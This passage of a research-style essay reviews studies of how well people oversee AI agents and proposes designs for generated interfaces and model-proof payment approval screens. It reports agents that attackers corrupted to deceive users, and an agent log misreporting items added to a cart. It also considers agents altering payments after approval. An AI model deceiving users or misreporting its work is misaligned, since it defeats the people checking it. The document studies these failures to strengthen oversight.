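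The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. In the other two it had a blatant defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the billing task, for example, the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, while the blatant one returned no totals. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round, and saw their results after the first round.

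People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 9 in 12 for the billing program, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Blatant defects have no comparable rate because nobody could move on until the checks passed.

Dissanayake and colleagues separately measured how carefully people thought they had checked, what they did, and whether they fixed the defect. The table compares the silent defects people fixed with those they missed.

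| Measure | Fixed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the program, first round (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the program, second round (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of that time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless as a sign of success. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only in comparisons between the same person's ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high thoroughness ratings did not check more than others. The extra time spent on fixed defects is harder to interpret because the repair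 itself takes time.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required checks, but often these extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes were made without a targeted test.

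In the billing program, a good test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. A bookkeeper who rereads the supplier's name and the amount is making a general check, and could do it carefully every month without catching a wrong account number. Comparing the account number with an old invoice is a targeted check. Even that might fail, since in five of the 35 cases people had the evidence in front of them and didn't recognise what it meant.

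The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses. Overall, people's eyes paused less often on tasks where they fixed the defect, about 147 times a minute compared with 167 on tasks where they missed it. But among the 16 people with one fix and one miss, eyes paused about seven more times a minute on the task they got right. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish fixes from misses either. The gaze measures don't show which line people read, so tracking whether a bookkeeper looked at the account number might be more useful.

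Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

The rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. People checked about as often, but more of their checks revealed the defect. They had practised by then, and the results had shown some of them that a program could pass its checks and still be wrong. One participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions". The first-round rate is therefore probably a better guide to how often people catch errors when they have no particular reason to expect one.

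A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall people fixed about the same share of silent defects before seeing a blatant one as after. If the effect is real, it would help little with invoices, since a wrong payment would nearly always follow a correct one.

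### A clearer record of the agent's work

Better displays might help people find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) explored this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people gave the agent three jobs and could watch and correct it. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of savings on aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none worked out the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the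 participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most.

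For the third study, the researchers built a new display that added requirements, assumptions and highlighted evidence to Magentic-UI's record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web and had about five minutes for each answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages the researchers published.

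| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

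The new display helped people find errors faster, but they did not find more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, entirely because people raised two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence could do harm. With the original display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one (average confidence 3.64 versus 5.05). With the new display, they were about equally sure (4.82 versus 4.71). If a company asked its bookkeepers to get a second opinion on any payment they felt unsure about, they would catch some missed errors with the original display and probably fewer with the new one. The averages for missed errors are based on only 11 cases per display, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

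Green tick marks may be partly responsible, since the researchers suspect that they made people more confident. The researchers prepared the list of requirements by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A payment screen could have the same effect if it put a tick beside "account checked" because the agent reported checking it.

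### Agents that deceive their users

An attacker can also corrupt an agent so that it misleads the person using it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice. They recruited 303 people online for what seemed to be ordinary work with AI agents. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails, comparing travel prices or preparing a medical report. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the agent's information, memory or tools so that it gave skewed results or mishandled private data.

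The participants did not know this. After each task, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's work had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They also compared three kinds of warning.

| Warning | Everyone | People with advanced IT or coding expertise | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder with every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
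| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues' tables suggest that participants in the group with the opening notice noticed something in 8.6% of tasks (about 47 of 549), although the paper describes 8.6% as the share of participants who noticed a deception. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once. Noticing something didn't mean understanding it, and the rate of correctly identifying the deception was only 2.7% in the group with the opening notice.

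Every task contained a deception, so the study couldn't measure how often people would have called an honest agent's work unusual. Some of the 8.6% may have been reacting to something other than the deception. The comparison of warnings also needs caution, because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

Experts did slightly worse than other participants whichever warning they saw. In one coding task with the opening notice, no experts noticed the deception, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's work and take for granted how it operates. But the differences are small, and they report no significance test. In Dissanayake's study, advanced programmers did best, perhaps because they could test the code directly. So a bookkeeper's knowledge of suppliers may help them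 spot a suspicious invoice, even if general technical expertise does not.

People were also poor judges of their own ability. Before the tasks, participants said how confident they were that they could spot problems in AI output. Those with high confidence noticed 8.0% of the deceptions and the rest noticed 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only 24% of people reported seeing the opening notice. The interrupting alert worked best, but its benefit depended on the task. Compared with the opening notice, it raised noticing from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel prices and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since it is easier to look over a letter than to verify an itinerary.

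This favours the panel that shows the old and new account numbers together, because the bookkeeper can compare them at a glance. But in the experiment, the researchers planted the deceptions themselves, so they knew when an alert was needed.

Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the deception often reported trusting AI agents more afterwards, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as evidence that the system was protecting them.

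### Why the rates differ

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

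| Study | Type of error | What people knew | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Planted defects in code that passed its checks | The checks covered only basics | 39% fixed | Not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | An agent's own mistakes in web research | They had to say whether each answer was correct | 54% | 8% with the original display, none with the new one |
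| Li and colleagues | Deception by a corrupted agent | Nothing about the deceptions | 8.6% to 25% noticed, depending on the warning | Not measured |
| Kaufman and Murali | Incorrect statements about code | They had to judge each statement | 49% | 26% |

People caught about half the errors when judging was their whole task. In the phishing tests, for example, participants who had to say which websites were real caught 53% of the forgeries. People caught far fewer errors when they were trying to get something else done. Li's participants noticed 8.6% of the deceptions with only an opening notice, and in the permission test that Anthropic reported, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. The programmers in Dissanayake's study came in between. They had a program to finish, but they were responsible for getting it right and knew the checks were limited.

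This pattern suggests that a bookkeeper would catch far more errors in a test that asks "is this payment correct?" than while approving payments on a busy afternoon. The evidence is indirect, because the studies also differed in how hard the errors were to see. For example, the deceptions in Li's study were meant to escape notice. None of these experiments gave two groups the same errors and told only one group to look for them.

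How often errors occur may matter too. Half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study were wrong, which gave people far more reason for doubt than a bookkeeper would have. Repeated success can make checking seem pointless. One person Dissanayake's team interviewed about everyday AI use described checking an agent's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Low stakes may also have made people less careful, as with the role players in the bank experiment. One of Dissanayake's programmers admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But people can also miss errors when the subject is serious. Li's participants noticed the deception in the medical task only 7.3% of the time, though they rated it the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5. They gave that rating after the researchers had revealed the problem, so they may not have recognized the danger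 while working.

Supervising an agent may narrow what people notice. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human supervision helped avoid more of the manipulative designs on websites, but supervisors were less aware of those designs than people who browsed alone, and their attention tended to follow the agent's path. A bookkeeper who follows an agent from invoice to payment could similarly overlook anything the agent ignored.

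### Whether polish makes people too confident

A polished generated screen might raise users' confidence, as the new display did in Grunde-McLaughlin's study. Chen and colleagues, who built a system that generates interfaces, warn that a tool-like appearance could make users trust false information, but they did not test this.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, of which 1,209 produced an artifact such as an app, an interactive tool, a document or code. In those conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in the others, but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1). One possible reason is that the artifacts look polished. Anthropic also mentions that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, and that people may test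 an app outside the conversation.

A closer example comes from *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), in which people with little experience of data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT and rarely verified them. Eight participants linked their trust to how clear the charts looked, even when the charts had design flaws they didn't recognise. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws.

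Requiring people to review an AI's work doesn't always stop them from trusting it without further checks. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing research literature that makes users stop at checkpoints. After a short session, its 63 users were neutral on average about trusting AI summaries without further checks, but 22 of them rated that trust 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants also rated the tool as easy to use, which is a reason not to treat a good usability score as evidence of careful checking.

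However, studies of generated material do not show a general rise in trust. In *Generative Tutorial* (2026), people followed AI-generated pictures and videos to do physical tasks such as arranging flowers. Nine said they trusted the generated guidance more, nine disagreed and six were neutral. One person trusted it more because the system had scanned the room first, but a generated picture of someone's own table can still show the wrong step.

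Visible mistakes can also destroy trust quickly. A participant in *DuetUI* (2025), a study of interfaces that a user and an agent build together, praised the system for keeping its layout generally consistent and called another tool "completely random". The same person said incorrect information had led to "the collapse of my trust", despite the consistent layout.

Lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to better checking either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that linked each claim in an AI answer to its evidence. People trusted the model less when they used the display, but their reliance on the model's work and their confidence didn't change significantly. Designers therefore can't use trust ratings in place of a test with real errors.

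No published study appears to have measured both confidence and error detection on a generated interface. The closest comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* measured efficiency. Reviewers saw either a generated screen or a text version of the same task, and the screens cut the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. Fewer exchanges save time, but they may also give people fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood them.

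### How much a stable layout has to protect

In the invented invoice example, 20 of every 1,000 payments are wrong. A bookkeeper would catch an average of 1.7 of them at the 8.6% rate from Li's study, 7.9 at Dissanayake's 39%, and 10.8 at Grunde-McLaughlin's 54%. A company that switches to generated screens can't lose more catches than its bookkeeper now makes, so each number is an upper limit on that loss.

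The loss would probably be smaller than that. People in the programming study caught most of the defects by testing a specific requirement, and those in the web study could look up the facts themselves. Both methods work on a changing screen, as long as it shows the necessary information.

But the limits could be too low for an experienced bookkeeper. In all three studies, the screens were new to most participants, who usually used them for an hour or less. The screens were stable, but the catch rates leave out any benefit from months of practice. The login experiments suggest that this benefit may be small, though nobody seems to have measured it for people who supervise agents.

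A small loss can also be a large share of what people catch. If one of the 1.7 catches depended on familiarity with the screen, switching to generated screens would let through only one more wrong payment per thousand, but the bookkeeper's catches would fall by more than half.

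## Choosing which parts of a generated interface stay the same

A company can keep some of the benefits of a familiar screen in a generated interface by holding certain parts constant and letting the model change the rest. Few systems do this yet. InfoQ (2026) reports a complaint from web-focused projects that chatbot-style generated interfaces are "disposable" and hard to keep consistent.

### Six layers of a screen

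Designers can choose separately whether each of at least six layers of a screen stays the same or varies. Keeping a layer the same preserves something the user has learned, but the screen may then suit a particular task less well.

| Layer | What fixing it preserves | What fixing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Order of information | The sequence in which the bookkeeper checks things, and a chance of noticing a gap in it | The most urgent item may come late, such as a due date that has already passed |
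| Position | The ability to look straight at the account number | Space for items that are often empty, and a layout that may not suit a phone |
| Component type | Knowing how to use each part and which values are editable | A clumsier display, such as forty separate cards for invoices that would fit in one table |
| Wording | Confidence that "account number" means the same thing every month | Labels that can't explain an unusual case, such as a refund |
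| Colour | A colour that always means a warning | Little, except in charts and for people who need different contrast |
| Effect of each control | Knowing what a button will do before pressing it | Almost nothing, because a new action can have its own button |

The first thing to keep the same in a generated interface is what each control does. If an account number moves, a bookkeeper may take longer to find it or may skip it, but it is still on the screen. Nothing on the screen would show that "Save draft" now sends payments.

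Whether to keep positions fixed is harder to decide. People can check more quickly when items stay in the same place, but the best layout for one invoice differs from the best layout for forty. No experiment appears to have varied the six layers one at a time and counted missed errors, so any ranking of the layers is a matter of judgment.

### Keeping the organisation while the layout changes

Designers use the term "information architecture" for the way a product groups, ranks and names its contents. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Maru*, describe a chat system that carries this organisation from one generated screen to the next. From 42 papers on how people organise information, they derived four kinds of rule, which they illustrate with a search for an apartment:

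- Partition rules put items into groups, such as apartments by neighbourhood.
- Hierarchy rules set which details belong under each item, such as the rent and commute.
- Order rules rank things, for example by putting distance from work ahead of price.
- Vocabulary rules record what the user means by a term. "Affordable" might mean under $1,800 a month.

Users can create a rule by stating it in the chat, editing a panel that lists the rules, or working directly with the items on screen. Sorting a list creates an order rule, and dragging a card to another group changes a partition rule. When the user makes a new request, a language model selects the rules that seem relevant. The system then picks a layout based on the request and the partition and hierarchy rules, and fills it in using all four kinds of rule. The apartments may therefore appear first on a map and later in a table, grouped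 by neighbourhood in both.

Twelve people tested the system. Each did one assigned task with Maru and another with a version that had no rules. One task was to compare jobs or graduate programmes, and the other was to plan a picnic for about 15 people. Participants had 25 minutes for each task, and they accepted or rejected every new screen based on whether it fitted their needs.

| Version | Screens accepted, first half of session | Screens accepted, second half |
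|---|---|---|
| Maru | 74% | 61% |
| Without rules | 71% | 33% |

Chance could explain Maru's smaller fall but not the fall without rules. People using Maru also needed fewer screens to get one they were satisfied with, an average of 5.6 compared with 7.8 without it. Nine of the twelve said Maru fitted their preferences better, but they felt about as much in control with it as without it (3.25 and 3.00 out of 5).

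Both versions received the user's earlier actions, and their prompts were about the same length. The version without rules received the actions as a plain log, which recorded, for example, that the user had moved an apartment to another tab. So a plain log was not enough to keep the screens in line with what the user wanted. However, Maru used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to apply the rules and plan layouts, and a newer model might make better use of the log.

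Maru's layout changes during use. Sessions included an average of 2.7 layout types, and 29 of the 45 layout changes were clearly linked to a newly created rule. A bookkeeper who sorted a list might therefore find the account number in a different place on the next screen. The study also measured approval, not error detection, and a user could approve a well-organised screen that shows the wrong account number.

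### Rules that outlive their use

Maru had no way to retire old rules. The average number of active rules rose from 15.2 in the first quarter of a session to 101.6 in the last. The two participants with the most rules, 194 and 198, accepted the smallest shares of their screens, 33% and 50%. Having so many rules may have made their screens worse, but people who disliked their screens may also have adjusted them more and so created more rules.

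Some rules carried over to tasks they didn't fit. One participant moved from comparing living costs to choosing a research lab and then rejected three screens in a row. Each screen used five or six rules from the earlier topic, including one that grouped information by housing. Across the study, participants rejected 23% of screens that used rules from another topic and 18% of those that used only relevant rules, so the average harm was modest.

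Kim and colleagues suggest tying each rule to the part of the task it came from, and giving less weight to rules that users have stopped acting on. This could work well for a sort order, but it would work badly for the account number. A bookkeeper can read the number every month without clicking on it, so the system would have no sign that anyone used it.

Users also create most rules without meaning to. Of the 838 user rules, 76% came from their work with the generated screens and only 3% from editing the panel. Removing a field from an item creates a rule that excludes that field. If a payment system worked this way, a bookkeeper who removed the account number one month to make room for a note might not see the number again.

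Showing people the rules is a partial safeguard. Participants accepted 88 of the 94 rules on which they gave explicit feedback, which suggests that they could recognise their own preferences. But they rarely opened the panel unprompted, so for payments the host application should reject any rule that hides the account number.

### Personalising without moving anything

Another approach keeps items in place and changes when they appear. In *Ephemeral Adaptation* (2009), Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues tested 16-item menus in which the three items the program predicted the user was likely to want appeared as soon as the menu opened. The other 13 faded in over a fraction of a second. The design relies on sudden appearances to draw the eye, though people can ignore them when they already know where to look.

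The first experiment had 24 participants, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following the instructions. The predictions were right 79% of the time for some participants and 50% of the time for the others. With the more accurate predictions, a half-second fade made people faster than an ordinary menu did, but a quarter-second fade gave no measurable benefit. With the less accurate predictions, neither fade differed measurably from the ordinary menu.

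The second experiment, with 24 new people, compared the half-second fade with a coloured background behind the predicted items. The predictions were again right 79% of the time. People were fastest with the fade, and they were no faster with the colour than with an ordinary menu. Even so, 12 people preferred the coloured version, while eight preferred the fade and four the ordinary menu.

This result is better than that of adaptive menus that moved items, and it suggests that software can respond to a person's habits while keeping a fixed layout. However, people took longer to select an item that the program had failed to predict. An agent that misread an invoice could make the same kind of mistake by drawing attention to the amount when the account number was wrong.

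A payment program could avoid this by using its records to choose which item to show first. If the account number differed from last month's, the new number would appear first and the rest of the screen would fade in around it. Nobody has tested this, and participants in the menu experiments were told which item to find. The cue lasts only half a second, so the screen would also need a lasting message for anyone who looked away.

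### What a component catalog fixes

Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) presented the A2UI toolkit as a way for agents to generate the interface that best suits the current conversation. Any consistency between interfaces has to come from the catalog and the host application.

In A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), the agent sends messages to a renderer, the part of the host application that draws the screen. One message creates an area of the screen, another lists the components to put in it, and another supplies the data. The basic catalog has 18 components, including text, cards, tabs, buttons and sliders. A2UI's *Defining Your Own Catalog* recommends that companies write their own catalogs, so that agents can use only the components and visual style that already exist in the company's app.

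A catalog can also limit how components fit together, for instance by allowing only menu items inside a menu. Since version 1.0 of A2UI, an agent can't send a colour theme when it creates a screen. By default, the renderer decides the colours, fonts and spacing, according to A2UI's *Theming & Styling*. But a catalog can offer colour as a setting, and the basic catalog lets the agent mark a button as "primary". That alone could make "Pay now" stand out more than "Check details".

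The agent still chooses which components to use, their order, whether they sit in rows or columns, and nearly all the wording. A button's label and its action are separate entries, so a button labelled "Save draft" can pass the format checks even if its action sends the payment. The spoken label for screen readers is also separate and overrides the visible one, so a blind bookkeeper could hear something different from what a colleague reads.

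The rules for how components fit together don't require any of them to appear, so a payment screen without the bank's warning can still be valid.

A company could make an A2UI interface more stable, because the agent can send new data without resending the components. The company could generate an invoice screen once, check it, store it and supply only the new values each month. This would be much like the menu that changed once and then stayed the same.

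A company could also define a single "payment details" component with fixed positions and labels for the payee, amount, account number and due date, and require all four values. The agent could then omit the whole component but not the account number alone, and the host application could block any approval screen that lacked the component. As with the declared specifications for what-if tools, the same data would always produce the same display. This design would be less flexible, because a payment in two currencies might have to wait until a developer extended the component.

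### Designing screens that nobody has seen

Even with a careful catalog of components, designers are still responsible for screens they will never see. In *GUIDE*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that designers can judge a generative interface only from samples. They also argue that approved components don't guarantee a consistent result, because a model can combine them in ways that clash with the rest of an app.

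GUIDE, a plug-in for the design program Figma, generates eight versions of a requested screen. The designer picks one and corrects it. The plug-in then revises a written style guide, adds the corrected screen to its examples, and adjusts a model that scores how well a screen matches the intended design. In the finished product, the system generates eight candidates for each request and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

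Twelve people with design experience each used the plug-in on two of four apps, correcting four screens per app. They then compared pairs of new screens, one from the system before their corrections and one from the system after, without knowing which was which. They preferred the later version in 61.5% of 239 comparisons. The rate was lowest for the payments app, at 53.3%.

Designers also disagreed about what counted as consistent. Two participants started with the same screens from a learning app, but one ended up with a lighter theme and the other with dark green headers. GUIDE can bring a system closer to one designer's taste, but a company would still have to decide whose taste to follow. The scoring model uses only screenshots, so it can't detect a button that looks right but does the wrong thing.

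Sampling is a poor way to find rare omissions. Suppose 1% of generated payment screens leave out the bank's warning. A designer who looked at eight screens would have a 92% chance of seeing no faulty ones (0.99⁸), and would need to look at about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Samples are useful for judging style, where an occasional mismatch does little harm, but a program should check every screen for anything that must always appear.

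### Controls that people return to

An agent might spend an afternoon working through forty invoices while the bookkeeper does other work and checks on it for a few seconds at a time. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discusses what should stay the same in the interface between these checks. It is a position paper illustrated with a desktop prototype, and it has no user study.

They argue that routine controls should keep their meaning and location, and that the system should generate new controls only when the user's goal requires them. If someone asks to switch the background music to instrumental jazz, the music selection changes, but the play and volume controls can stay where they are. When the next track starts, only the title needs to change.

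If an action becomes unavailable, the interface should show this rather than give the same control another effect. The bookkeeper's "Pause" button, for example, should turn grey after the last invoice rather than become "Start next batch", because someone who has used the button all afternoon may press it without reading the label.

Jin and colleagues identify two further problems that matter for payments. Updates can shift the layout just as the user is about to click, which could happen if an agent adds its findings to a screen while someone is reading it. A compact screen with only the most-used controls can also hide necessary ones that are rarely used. A bookkeeper might need "Report a wrong account" once a year, but it should still have a permanent place because the consequences of not finding it are serious. Frequent use is also a weak guide to which controls to keep, since people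 may use a control often simply because it is easy to reach.

### The choice for the monthly invoice

The table applies these findings to the bookkeeper's screen. It includes a column for when the fixed parts may change, because Maru's difficulties came partly from rules with no end date.

| Part of the screen | Fixed | Free to vary | When the fixed part may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee, amount, account number and due date | Order, position, labels and component type | The values | When the company redesigns the screen and tells its staff |
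| Bank warnings | A reserved place, which shows "No warnings" when there are none | The number and length of the warnings | When the company redesigns the screen |
| Approve, save and reject buttons | Position, wording, colour and effect | Whether each one is available | When the company redesigns the screen |
| Invoices waiting for approval | Column names and their meaning | Sorting and grouping, as the bookkeeper prefers | Column names at a redesign; the bookkeeper's preferences end with the batch unless saved |
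| Supplier's payment history | A place below the payment details | Chart, table or list, and the period covered | When the bookkeeper asks |
| The agent's explanation | A label identifying it as the agent's | Wording, length and examples | When the company redesigns the screen |

Keeping the top three rows the same makes them fit the task somewhat less closely. The payment details take up the same space even when the bookkeeper mainly wants to see the history, and a blank line for warnings would look tidier than "No warnings". In return, the bookkeeper learns that the bank checks every payment.

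Refunds and changes to a supplier's bank details don't fit this screen well, so each would need a fixed screen of its own.

### Signs of a poor choice

When too little stays the same, people look for ways to keep what they had. In the version of Maru without rules, some participants pasted in their earlier requests with new conditions added. Others stopped generating screens and went back to an old one that still worked. One participant complained that the system created a new calendar instead of using the one it had already made.

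A bookkeeper in this position might scroll up and down before approving, click where a button used to be, or ask the agent where the account number has gone. Some might keep a screenshot of last month's invoice to compare. Host applications can record most of this behaviour, and a company could look for it in the first few weeks after introducing generated screens.

Too much sameness in an interface is harder to spot than too little, because people who ignore changed values look efficient. A bookkeeper might approve every payment in two seconds, including one with a new account number. Speed alone is weak evidence of a problem, since practice also makes people faster at checking. It is more useful to compare payments where something important has changed with payments where nothing has. If the bookkeeper spends no longer on the changed ones and never opens the supplier's history, they probably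 aren't reading the values.

A layout can also be stable but unsuitable. People may then keep a separate spreadsheet for information it lacks, or undo the same outdated grouping every time it appears. Designers can tell from these workarounds which part of the layout to let change.

Complaints are a less complete guide, because people will complain about a missing button they need to finish a task but not about a bank warning they never knew existed.

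## Building approval screens the model cannot alter

A payment screen can look the same every month and still show the wrong payment. A "payment details" component with fixed positions controls only where the account number appears. If the agent's model supplies the number, the same model both prepares the transfer and describes it to the bookkeeper.

The screen may then show the right account number while the transfer uses a different one, or display "account verified" when no program has verified the account. A familiar layout would make either mistake more convincing.

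The alternative is a fixed approval screen, which the host application draws from the action's real data and the model cannot change.

### Five steps from proposal to payment

For the monthly invoice, the process could work like this:

1. The agent sends the host application a proposed payment with named fields for the supplier, account number, amount and due date.
2. The host application stores a copy that the agent cannot edit.
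3. It displays the stored values in a fixed format, outside the area where generated content appears.
4. The bookkeeper approves or rejects the payment with a control that only the host application can operate.
5. The host application sends the stored copy to the bank, once. If any value changes before then, the approval lapses and the bookkeeper sees a new screen.

The stored copy is needed because an agent can keep working while someone reads. Without it, the agent could change the amount between the display and the payment, and the bookkeeper would have approved a different amount from the one paid.

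The process also depends on the agent having no other way to pay, since an agent that knows the company's bank password can skip the approval screen. The model may also write free text, such as the payment reference. The host application should label this text as the agent's wording in case it contains something like "checked by the bank".

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people catch more agent errors on an approval screen the model cannot alter than on one the model draws. The argument for screens the model cannot alter is that they remove one kind of error, a mismatch between what the screen shows and the actual transfer.

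### Proving which program drew the window

In computer security, a trusted path is a protected connection between a person and a particular program. The person needs to know that a request comes from that program, and no other program should be able to read the answer. An approval screen needs a trusted path because a generated page could contain a copy of the screen.

People are not good at recognising such copies. *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2012 experiment in which 504 people reviewed online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website. It told people they needed new software, then showed an imitation of the window in which Windows or a Mac asks for the computer's password. Afterwards, 95 people (19%) admitted they had typed their real password.

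The most effective imitation copied the Windows prompt that asks for permission to install software, and 57 of the 192 people who saw it (30%) gave their real password. Unlike the genuine prompt, the imitation did not dim the rest of the screen. One version told people to verify that the publisher was Microsoft, and the fake prompt listed Microsoft as the publisher. A generated page could similarly reassure a bookkeeper by displaying its own "account checked" line.

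Many of those who refused had another reason. Of 356 people who typed no password and explained why, 209 worried that the new software might be harmful, and 173 thought the window might steal their password. Familiarity helped some people. Several Mac users knew that the real window appears in the centre of the screen, and one Windows user remembered installing the same software without a password.

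Researchers had been trying to build a trusted path into web browsers for years. *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (2005) cites work from 1997 showing that a malicious site could forge many of the signs people use to identify a server. In 2005, Rachna Dhamija and Doug Tygar proposed Dynamic Security Skins, which used personal pictures to make forgery harder.

Dhamija's *Trustworthy User Interface Design* describes a browser window used only for entering a username and password. The user's own photograph covers the window, including the text boxes, so an attacker who doesn't know the photograph can't copy the window. The website also generates an abstract image for each transaction, and the browser independently calculates what that image should be. If the images match, the page comes from the right server.

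Dhamija's *Security Skins* reports an informal first test in which everyone noticed when the password window showed the wrong photograph or none at all. But some people thought a missing photograph meant the software wasn't working, and one typed two characters of the password before realising. Some said they would not always compare the images, including one who said "after a while I might ignore it". These people had only just chosen their photographs. In the later bank experiments, most customers entered their passwords even though their pictures were missing.

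An approval is easier to protect than a password. If someone types a password into a fake window, the attacker can use it elsewhere. But if a bookkeeper presses "Approve" on an imitation payment screen, no money moves, because the host application accepts approvals only from its own screen. The bookkeeper therefore doesn't have to spot the imitation. A generated page could still do harm by showing false details just before the real screen appears, if the bookkeeper then approves the payment without checking the details on the real screen.

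### Paying through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI introduced a payment approval step for its dots in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, users of ChatGPT Wallet save a card once and can then ask a dot to buy something. Before the dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and selected card, then authorises the purchase with biometrics such as Face ID or Touch ID. The feature is rolling out gradually to adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

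Wallet gives the checkout a substitute payment credential, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. This makes it harder for the agent to pay another way. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether the credential works only for the approved merchant and total, or which part of the software fills in the review screen. Those details determine whether the actual purchase can differ from the one the user approved.

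The choice of fields also limits what a user can catch. The four fields OpenAI lists would expose a wrong total or an unfamiliar shop, but they don't include a delivery address. Even when biometrics confirm that the right person approved, that person may not have read the screen.

OpenAI also warns that approval alone does not confirm an order, and tells users to check the merchant's confirmation. A payment program could do this check itself by comparing the bank's receipt with the stored copy.

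### Choosing which actions need approval

Asking users to approve every action can cause approval fatigue, so a system needs a rule for when to ask. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Microsoft's research agent. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible.

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve or reject it |
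| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The agent proceeds |

The outer two rows are predictable because the answer depends on a label that the agent can't change. The middle row is less predictable because a language model has to classify each click, and clicking a button can turn a page or send money. If the model classifies a payment as harmless, the user never sees an approval request. Any model used for this can also repeat the agent's mistake, for instance by relying on the same misleading button label.

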